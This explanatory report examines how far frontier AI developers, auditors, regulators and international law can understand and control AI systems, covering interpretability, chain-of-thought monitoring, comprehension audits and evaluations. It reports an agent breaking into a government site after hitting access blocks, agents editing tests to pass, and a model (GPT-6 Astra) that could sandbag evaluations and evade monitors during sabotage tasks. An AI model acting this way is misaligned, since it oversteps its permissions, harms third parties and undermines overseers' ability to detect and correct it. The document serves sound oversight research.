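# How far AI developers, regulators and international law can understand and control frontier AI systems

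## Who builds frontier AI systems and who is supposed to oversee them

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time, together with the tools and software around it. The same general-purpose model can summarise a contract, write a program and answer a question about chemistry, whereas most earlier AI products did one job each. A small number of companies, the developers, train frontier models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and their competitors include DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France. Far more firms only use or resell what the developers make. Few others can afford to become developers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch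 at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

Governments have begun to regulate frontier AI developers, and outside organisations have begun to test their models. Both depend heavily on what the developers tell them. The developers can only partly explain and predict their own systems' behaviour, because of how they build them.

### How a developer makes a model

The core of a frontier system is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are random at first and the output is noise, until training adjusts the weights.

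The first and longest stage is pretraining. A language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. If the text reads "the treaty entered into force" and the model gave "force" a probability of 10 per cent, the algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. The process repeats over billions or trillions of examples and, according to Bengio and colleagues, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently and has absorbed a great deal of information, but makes a poor assistant.

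Post-training makes the base model useful. It continues the imitation training on smaller sets of chosen examples and adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect which of two answers people preferred, or an automatic check such as whether code passes its tests. Developers also use this stage to train models to write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they are used.

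Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model that staff can test, return to or use. A test result therefore applies to the checkpoint tested, and a later one may behave differently.

The developer then combines the model with other software to form a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat interface, content filters and web access to the model GPT-5. The first users are often the company's own staff. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it, and stress that such a system is already in use for real work. The internal version may also be riskier than any the public uses, because companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any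 request, and an internal research system may have permission to change experimental code or launch new training runs.

Release is the last stage, and some models are never released. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, so it can still change or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, but then it cannot recall the copies.

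### Why a trained model has no specification

An ordinary program's source code sets out what the computer will do, so if a bank's software turns down a loan, an engineer can find the line responsible. Developers of frontier models also write code, but it describes the network's layout and the training procedure, not how to answer a medical question or what to do on finding someone else's password. The model's behaviour in those cases comes from its weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone with the file of weights can read every number, but none stands for a rule, because each behaviour depends on a great many weights that also contribute to other behaviours.

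The training objective cannot replace the missing specification, because it scores behaviour on only a finite set of cases. Many different settings of the weights would earn the same scores on those cases but produce different behaviour elsewhere. For example, a model rewarded for producing code that passes tests may have learned to write correct code, or to get past tests by any available means. Both tendencies earn the same scores unless the training tests distinguish between them.

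Developers publish documents about how their models should behave. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft AI released a draft code of conduct in September 2026 under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown, and that Anthropic's published rules contain a similar prohibition. Such documents describe what the company is aiming for in training, but someone has to investigate a particular checkpoint to find out whether it complies.

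### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot takes in text and returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is a model that people give a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser, the ability to run code, or login credentials, and that chooses its own sequence of actions. The Live Science article *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* describes how the model selects a step, observes the result and uses it to select the next.

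That openness makes the lack of a specification matter more. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of twenty steps can follow 10^20 different sequences, too many for anyone to review in advance. The person who set the task would have forbidden some of those sequences if they had thought of them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government statistics site after it ran into access blocks.

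### Who sees what

Four groups have a part in overseeing frontier AI systems: developers, outside auditors, regulators, and countries in their dealings with one another. Developers are the first overseers of their own systems. Outside auditors, such as METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, assess a developer's models, practices or claims. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, does similar work, testing frontier models without regulating them. Regulators apply law to companies. The main laws so far are the European Union's AI Act, with a Code of Practice that explains the Act's duties for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Most countries host no frontier developer.

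The table shows what each normally sees. For the regulators it follows the reading of the three laws by Kwon and Casper.

| Stage | Developer | Outside auditor | Regulator | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Data, weights, checkpoints, test scores | Nothing without an invitation | The developer's safety framework (its own rules for dangerous capabilities) | Public statements |
| Internal deployment | Usage logs and any incidents it notices | What the developer agrees to show | Confidential quarterly risk summaries (California, New York); mainly the safety framework (EU) | Public statements |
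| Release | Full test results and known weaknesses | The product, sometimes with early access | A detailed model report (EU); published safety documents | The product and published documents |
| After release | Usage across all its customers | The product, user reports, press coverage | Incident reports, user complaints, press coverage | Harm on their own territory, and any notice the developer gives |

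The EU requires developers to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. California gives them 15 days to report and New York gives them 72 hours.

Of the areas in the table, internal deployment has the least oversight relative to what is at stake. Outsiders can learn about a public product from customer complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage, but they have none of these sources for an internal system. The main disclosure duties for AI begin at release. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist or what they can do. They contrast this with two older industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at nuclear plants with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

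In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) see the same gap and point out that developers use these highly capable models to automate AI research. They propose that developers disclose information on each internal model's capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance, some publicly and some in the private reports that the new laws require.

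How developers work with outside evaluators varies a good deal. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to its staff and to scores for unreleased models. But Diario Popular reports in *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* that the company then cut from the published study most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The access was voluntary, so another developer could decline to give it.

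### Control of the system and control of the company

The question of whether frontier AI is under control has two parts. The first is whether a developer can monitor, constrain and stop its system. The second is whether a government can find out what the developer is doing and make it act differently.

Rosenbacke and colleagues make a closely related distinction between technical and institutional control. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. It begins inside the company, with whoever could halt a training run, and extends to the regulator. In their account, the necessary powers are divided among groups that no structure connects. Companies build systems and make the decisions, independent evaluators can examine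 systems and issue warnings, and governments can regulate, but only within their borders.

Either relation can exist without the other. A company might be able to shut down any of its models within a minute, even though no official has the power to make it do so. Or a government might have that power but gain little from it because the company has lost track of what its agents are doing.

The state depends on the developer for information, though. OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Even a strict reporting duty could not have given a regulator an explanation in May, because the company did not have one. Once a company does understand an incident, it can still be slow to tell the government. The Australian government has criticised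 OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell it about the June break-in, Live Science reports.

### Where international law comes in

A state controls the companies on its territory through its own law. International law governs what states owe each other, and three forms of it matter here. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that have consented to it. Custom consists of rules that grow out of the general practice of states, when they follow that practice because they believe the law requires it. It can bind a state that has signed no treaty. Soft law consists of declarations, recommendations and standards that states adopt without making them legally binding. An example is UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* offers as one basis for wider cooperation.

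International law mainly binds states. OpenAI is not a party to any treaty, so a treaty on frontier AI would apply to it only if a government turned the terms into domestic law and enforced them. Although 27 countries share the EU's AI Act, it binds companies directly and in practice works as regulation.

Mail & Guardian notes that most countries in Africa and the wider Global South use frontier models but do not produce them, and that they may bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud, cyberattacks and lost work. These countries have no developers to regulate, so they can regulate only what companies sell or run on their territory. Beyond that, they have to deal with the states that host developers.

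### The Collingridge dilemma

Regulators faced a version of this problem long before AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave it its standard form in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) sets out his reasoning. While a technology is young, society can still change its course but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects become apparent, the technology has spread and, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow", because firms, investments and habits have grown up around it, a condition he called entrenchment.

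To keep technology controllable, Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to fix, and to keep alternatives open. He was wary of projects with long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI has at least the high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to 517 billion dollars in the eleven months to August 2026.

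Bengio and colleagues call much the same problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. The pace of development makes waiting harder to defend. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* lists three new model families between April and early September 2026: GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.6 in July, then GPT-6. A regulator relying on quarterly summaries would have received about one for each family.

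METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research. Diario Popular reports METR's caveats that the 80 per cent figure is highly uncertain and that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026) sounds stronger than METR's finding that the company's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants.

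*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, disputes the starkest form of the dilemma, in which control always comes too early or too late, because several societies have managed dangerous technologies. Some cases were easy because the technology was new but the harm was familiar, as with a new factory that emits a known pollutant. Civil aviation and nuclear power were harder because nobody could fully calculate their risks in advance. Control was nevertheless strong, because the hazards were confined to a limited number of facilities or standardised designs, competent organisations ran them, engineers added many layers of redundant protection, and hardly anyone disputed the need for strict rules. On this view, knowledge and control can vary separately, and more of one can make up for less of the other.

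The objection works against fatalism, but it offers only limited reassurance about AI. The article counts artificial intelligence among its hard cases because the term loosely covers many different capabilities, and rules aimed at AI in general are likely to miss the actual risks. That judgement predates today's frontier models and now looks somewhat too pessimistic in one respect. A few companies with enormous computing facilities train these models, so the situation resembles the nuclear case more than it does a diffuse technology, although the resemblance weakens once a developer publishes a model's weights. The article also notes that knowledge of a complex system is poorest just after a major innovation and improves as operators gain experience with a stable design. Aviation and nuclear power had time for this, but frontier developers have been replacing their designs every few months.

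## What it means to understand an AI system

The claim that nobody understands frontier AI can mean several things, and developers do better on some of them than on others. For example, a coding agent that cannot get its program to pass a test might edit the test instead. A researcher could try to explain the edit by finding the computations inside the model that led to it and showing that changing them would have prevented it. A supervisor could read the chain of thought that the model wrote before it acted. An auditor could ask the staff who trained the model whether they understand their own work well enough to know, for instance, that their scoring program gave full marks for edited tests. A forecaster could try to predict from the agent's behaviour in evaluations how often it will edit tests in future.

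Someone can succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others. Engineers may know every line of their training code without knowing what happens inside the network it produces. An interpretability researcher might find the cause of the edit inside the network without knowing which part of training put it there.

### How researchers look inside a network

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal calculations. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every input, so they contain the information the model has computed about that input. In a transformer, the design used for today's language models, each token has a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and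 adds to. At the first layer, the residual stream encodes little more than which token it belongs to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts it into a score for every token that could come next.

Researchers search these lists for features, which are directions in the space of activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. If an activation points strongly along the "spider" direction, the model is representing spiders at that point in the text. Networks appear to represent far more concepts than they have numbers by giving each concept its own combination of many numbers, so inspecting the numbers one at a time rarely helps. Researchers often separate these combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. They then label each entry according to the texts that switch it on.

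So far this is only a correlation. To test whether a feature affects the output, researchers add it, remove it or replace it with another while the model is running. They leave the rest of the activation unchanged and let the later layers run. If the output changes in the way the label predicts, the feature is part of the cause.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied this approach to Anthropic's Claude models with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. They wanted to find the internal representations that a model can put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the residual stream at one token would change the residual stream at the final layer, both for that token and for every later one. Mathematicians call a table of such sensitivities a Jacobian. They then averaged these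 tables over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and h_final is the residual stream at the last layer. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, and then by the model's output matrix, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The few highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation disposes the model to say, now or later. The averaging matters because a calculation on a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to use a word with effects specific to that prompt.

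One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the procedure on 50 questions with an unstated middle step. The swap moved the answer matching the new word to first place in 70 per cent of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

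Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the "spider" direction already contained some "8". If it did, swapping the animal would have changed the answer directly and revealed nothing about intermediate reasoning. Swapping the animal took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal first and then works out how many legs it has.

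They call the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can account for the J-space. About 25 directions are typically active in it at once. Suppressing the ten strongest at each token across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero, but barely reduced performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and extracting answers from a passage.

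The lens has some promise for safety work. In tests of Claude's behaviour, it showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's output contained no such thing. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". It also picked up signs that a model recognised it was being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness. But the researchers knew in advance what was wrong with the malicious model. Finding a fault nobody has thought of, in a model that handles millions of requests, is much harder.

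### How much stays unexplained

The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations (how much they vary from one input to another). That share does not measure how much of the model's behaviour the lens captures. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, with 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a part outside it. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, and swapped one part or the other for that of a substitute item. The substitute appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials when they swapped the part inside the J-space, and in 5 per cent when they swapped the part outside it. Much of what lies outside the J-space seems to deal with syntax and bookkeeping.

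The failed swaps are a better guide to what remains unexplained. On the questions with an unstated middle step, 30 per cent of swaps failed to produce the predicted answer even on the larger models. In another experiment, the researchers exchanged one concept for another across 16 kinds of question, for example replacing "France" with "China" in questions about a country's capital, language and continent. Only 76 of 192 attempts succeeded, rising to 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Some failures may have occurred because the lens is imprecise, not because the model reasoned in another way. Still, these questions had one-word answers and middle steps that the researchers had identified beforehand, whereas an agent's decision to edit a test may depend on thousands of tokens of context, with no single step to swap.

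An accurate lens reading shows that a concept is present in the model, but not whether it affects the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens for both tasks before the swap, but it affected only the first. Somebody who sees "manipulation" in the lens therefore needs a further experiment to find out whether the concept is influencing what the model does.

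The lens has technical limits too. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network. Outsiders can try it on models whose weights are public, and *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on one such model. But checking the results on Claude requires access to Claude's weights, which Anthropic has not made public.

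Interpretability can explain some short pieces of reasoning and raise suspicions about longer ones, but it cannot yet fully explain why a frontier agent did what it did over a long task.

### Why a chain of thought is evidence but not proof

Reading a model's chain of thought takes much less effort than tracing its activations, and developers do it on a large scale, generally with another AI model as the reader. The chain of thought is likely to be informative because a model can use an intermediate result in later steps once it has written it down, and on long problems it often relies on these written steps. Gurnee and colleagues found some support for this. Suppressing the J-space damaged a model's performance on maths problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. They suggest that the writing replaces something the model would otherwise have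 to hold internally. OpenAI tested chain-of-thought monitoring with 13 evaluations across 24 environments and found that monitors with access to the reasoning were far more effective than monitors that saw only outputs.

However, nothing in training guarantees that the chain of thought faithfully reports the model's computation. The model generates it token by token, like any other text, and reinforcement learning mostly scores the final result. The model may not write down the step that determined its answer, as in the spider example, or it may give plausible reasons that played no such role. It may also learn to leave out whatever a monitor would object to. If an agent writes that it will edit the test because nobody will check, its supervisors therefore have strong grounds for concern, but the absence of such a statement is weaker evidence that the agent is behaving well.

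In September 2026 OpenAI reported that this evidence had become weaker. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the model's monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes, "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could underperform in evaluations on purpose without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks that the company had set. The model's system card, quoted by Gizmodo, says that just telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

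Reasoning models have quickly become better at controlling their chains of thought. Earlier in 2026, around the time it released GPT-5.4, OpenAI reported that they struggled to do this, and presented the finding as good news for monitoring. Forkast, a news site, puts this ability at 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra. These figures are second-hand, but their direction agrees with OpenAI's own statement.

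People disagree about why Astra is hard to monitor. The model uses a technique called recurrent depth, in which it passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. Fortune (2026) reports that some of the reasoning therefore never takes the form of natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Gizmodo reports that an OpenAI researcher attributes the difficulty to the model's greater intelligence, not its architecture. A developer can drop an architecture, but if more capable models need to write down less of their reasoning, monitoring will get harder with each generation whatever the design. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Pachocki as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain of thought] monitoring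 is progressively diminishing".

OpenAI offers reasons not to overreact. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

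The last figure is hard to interpret. If the system that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, fewer flags could mean either that the model misbehaved less or that its chain of thought revealed less. OpenAI's other alignment tests may help to distinguish between these explanations. The company concludes that developers need ways of auditing alignment that go beyond the chain of thought. Interpretability is the obvious candidate, but it is still some way from being able to do this.

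### How much of the work AI now does

Until recently, people produced all the code, data and experiments that went into a network, so developers could be expected to understand these, whatever they knew about the finished network. AI now writes much of the code, according to company figures collected in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, with engineers approving it. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's software. OpenAI's president also gave a figure of 80 per cent.

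The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of lost understanding, because an engineer who plans a program in detail, has a model write it and then reads the result may understand it well. Anthropic's measure of research automation is more relevant. It uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research institute, to sort research tasks by how much of the work AI does. In August 2026, over 90 per cent of the work was at the level "AI collaborates" or higher. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, which means that it mostly completes those tasks from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

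That definition is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, since a person stays in charge throughout. But as Bodkin and colleagues point out, the definition does not require the person to understand what they approve. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a measure of what its staff understand. Both count how often people intervene in an agent's work, but someone who understands the code may intervene as often as someone who keeps asking for another attempt until the program runs.

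Some staff at AI developers doubt how well they understand their own work. Anthropic's own report quotes an employee who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". These remarks do not show how common the experience is, but neither person has an obvious reason to exaggerate it.

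The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over routine work and leaves people to monitor the system and step in when it fails. Stepping in requires practised skill and an up-to-date understanding of the process. People lose both when they stop doing the work, so as automation improves, they become less prepared for the failures that remain.

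### What AI assistance does to programmers' understanding

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested part of Bainbridge's argument in an experiment with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 26 to work with an AI assistant and 26 to work without one. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio and was told to finish as quickly as possible. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could produce complete and correct code for both tasks on request. Afterwards, without AI, all the participants took a 27-point quiz on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

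The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, a fairly large difference of 0.74 standard deviations. If the assistant had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred (p = 0.010). Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without in its own summary, although 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a supervisor of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI did better on these questions because it had run into more errors and had to fix them.

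The AI group was only slightly faster, taking about 23 minutes on average compared with 25 for the other group, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). However, everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while four people in the other group did not. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions to the assistant. An earlier pilot with 20 people had found that AI clearly increased speed and lowered quiz scores even more than in this study.

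The averages conceal big differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants into six patterns.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it repeatedly to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
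| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The table is weak evidence for how people should use AI, because the groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach. People who were keen to learn may have asked more questions. The randomised comparison between the two main groups is solid evidence.

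It is uncertain how far this result applies to a frontier developer. Freelance and professional programmers spent half an hour on a library they had never seen, using an assistant several generations behind today's agents, and took the quiz immediately afterwards. A senior researcher has years of knowledge that a half-hour task cannot erode. But Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, because people no longer need to work out what to ask. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews similar experiments and finds a recurring pattern in which AI improves immediate performance while people's later performance without it stays flat or falls. It does not claim that AI is eroding skills across the workforce, and argues that existing statistics could hardly detect such a decline.

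The finished work does not reveal the difference either. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and points out that two people may submit the same AI-assisted solutions when only one has learned anything. Yao's results suggest that contests which ban AI and supervise entrants in person do distinguish the two. The supervision matters because in two early pilots by Shen and Tamkin, a quarter to a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

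### Comprehension audits

If the output cannot show whether people understand it, their understanding has to be tested directly. Lin and colleagues, in a 2026 paper that Bodkin and colleagues build on, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, a minimum level of human understanding below which oversight is only a formality. They suggest periodically testing people without AI assistance to check whether they meet it. Bodkin and colleagues accept the principle but note that it comes with no procedure for frontier developers and no binding consequence. They try to supply both with their comprehension audits.

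Each audit covers one contribution, meaning a piece of research work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe, an added dataset or a completed experiment. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes or hundreds of simultaneous agent runs. The core contributors are the people who directed the work and accepted the results, and they answer for all of it, however much of it AI did. The auditors examine them as a group. No single person has to know everything, but each important aspect needs at least one member who can explain it.

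The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last ninety minutes. Auditors with expertise in the field first study the code, the experiments and the records of decisions. They then call the meeting at short notice, so nobody has time to cram. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. The auditors want to establish what contributors understood when they approved the work, so contributors must say if they learned something afterwards.

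Contributors need to understand some subjects more deeply than others. The "deep understanding" tier requires thorough knowledge of the architecture and design, the software's behaviour, and the process contributors followed, including why they made each important change. The "familiarity" tier requires a good grasp of the key findings and the analysis of results, along with evidence of proper care. The "limited" tier covers the model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour, which contributors need not understand better than the industry as a whole does.

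An audit ends in a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. After a failure, the contributors stop developing the contribution, and the company pauses the release of every system that depends on it until the auditors verify that the gap is closed. The pause also covers non-public use, so it would apply to internal deployment, where outside oversight is weakest. An executive takes responsibility for fixing the problem. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw its existing releases. The company can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no disciplinary action, because fear of punishment would give them more reason to hide what they do not know.

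Auditing everything would be impossible, so the scheme relies on sampling. If a fraction p of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits all miss the failures is (1 − p)^n. If a quarter would fail, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If one in twenty would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Random sampling is therefore good at detecting a general decline in understanding but poor at finding a single badly understood component. To find one, auditors would have to follow warning signs, such as code that nobody seems to have reviewed.

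Bodkin and colleagues looked for such signs in 2,135 open-source AI repositories from 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the three quarters to June 2026. They examined pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague can review before they go into the software. By the end, 17 per cent of pull requests showed traces of AI use, a minimum because much AI use leaves no trace. The median regular contributor was submitting 183 per cent more code. Human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their earlier rate on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent on the others.

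These figures are consistent with reviewers being as diligent as before but overwhelmed. If they left as many comments as in 2024 on nearly three times as much code, the rate per line would fall to about 35 per cent of its 2024 level. About 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI still received a human review, as in 2024. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. The clearest gap in coverage was for 42 accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of their pull requests, or about 40 per cent in repositories that stayed active throughout, compared with around half in 2024.

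The number of comments is only a proxy for understanding. A reviewer may read carefully and have nothing to say, or AI tools may have fixed the small errors that used to attract comments. The data also come from open-source projects rather than frontier developers, whose internal review records outsiders cannot see. The data do support a narrower claim by Bodkin and colleagues, that AI can produce more output than humans can oversee long before any of it is too difficult for an expert to follow.

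Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a frontier developer. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, with two full-time auditors who have no power to stop anything. They estimate the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the company's, a trivial amount for a frontier developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to host embedded evaluators, though neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

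The main objection in principle is that human comprehension may no longer be the right thing to protect. AI reviewers can read every line without getting tired, and if they catch more errors than people do, insisting on human understanding could slow the work without making it safer. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate, and that even the groups that want to fully automate AI research describe its safety as an unsolved problem. Their position is the stronger one on current evidence, but it would weaken if AI reviewers proved good at catching deliberately planted errors. Even then, it would be unclear who understands the AI reviewers, which are themselves trained models with no specification.

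### What the audits leave out

The "limited" tier does not require staff to explain why their model behaves as it does, which is the difficult part of understanding frontier models. The exemption is unavoidable, because no team at any company could meet such a requirement, but it means that a team can pass without being able to explain its model's behavior.

If the trainers of the agent that edits its tests could describe their scoring program perfectly, defend every design decision and report their results accurately, they would deserve to pass. They might still not know whether the model had learned to write correct code or only to get past the tests. Bodkin and colleagues compare their scheme with the licensing of nuclear operators, but concede that those operators run systems whose theoretical principles are well understood. An operator can predict much more about a reactor from its design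 than an engineer can predict about a model from its training code.

The exemption also ties the standard to what the industry knows. Auditors can ask for more if interpretability improves, but the audits put no pressure on developers to invest in it or to avoid designs that are harder to interpret.

Yet the audits would still catch gaps in a team's understanding that can be fixed without a theory of neural networks. A scoring program that rewards edited tests has an ordinary bug, which anyone who has read the code can find, but it will go unnoticed if an agent wrote the code and a hurried researcher approved it. The audits also cover the model's behaviour indirectly, because the proposed grading rules require contributors to know which anomalies and failures are on record and what they changed in response. A team that had logged a suspicious jump in test scores but never investigated it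 would have trouble passing, even though nobody had asked it to explain the network. If nobody had noticed the jump, the auditors would have to find it themselves.

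## Why tests do not settle how a system will behave

Developers who cannot explain how a model works can still try to predict its behaviour by running evaluations. They give the model a set of tasks, record what it does and infer what it will do in use. The inference holds only if the tested cases resemble the later ones in whatever ways affect the model's behaviour.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about release and safeguards to levels of risk and, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out, they rely on evaluations to judge whether a model has reached those levels.

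An evaluation can measure a system's capability (what it can do) or its propensity (what it tends to do). A coding agent with the access and skill to edit the tests that check its code has the capability to do so. If it edits them in 3 of every 100 tasks, that rate is its propensity on tasks of that kind. Testers measure capability by telling the system to do something and helping it as much as they can. They measure propensity by giving it an ordinary task and watching whether it does the same thing unasked.

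### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

A capability test establishes a minimum for what a model can do. If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do that task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the testers may also have given it too little time, poor tools or badly worded instructions. It may also have failed on purpose, which GPT-6 Astra could do without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to.

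Test results depend a good deal on time and money. Evaluators normally cap the amount of computing an agent may use, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the cap changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve and even how fast frontier systems appear to improve.

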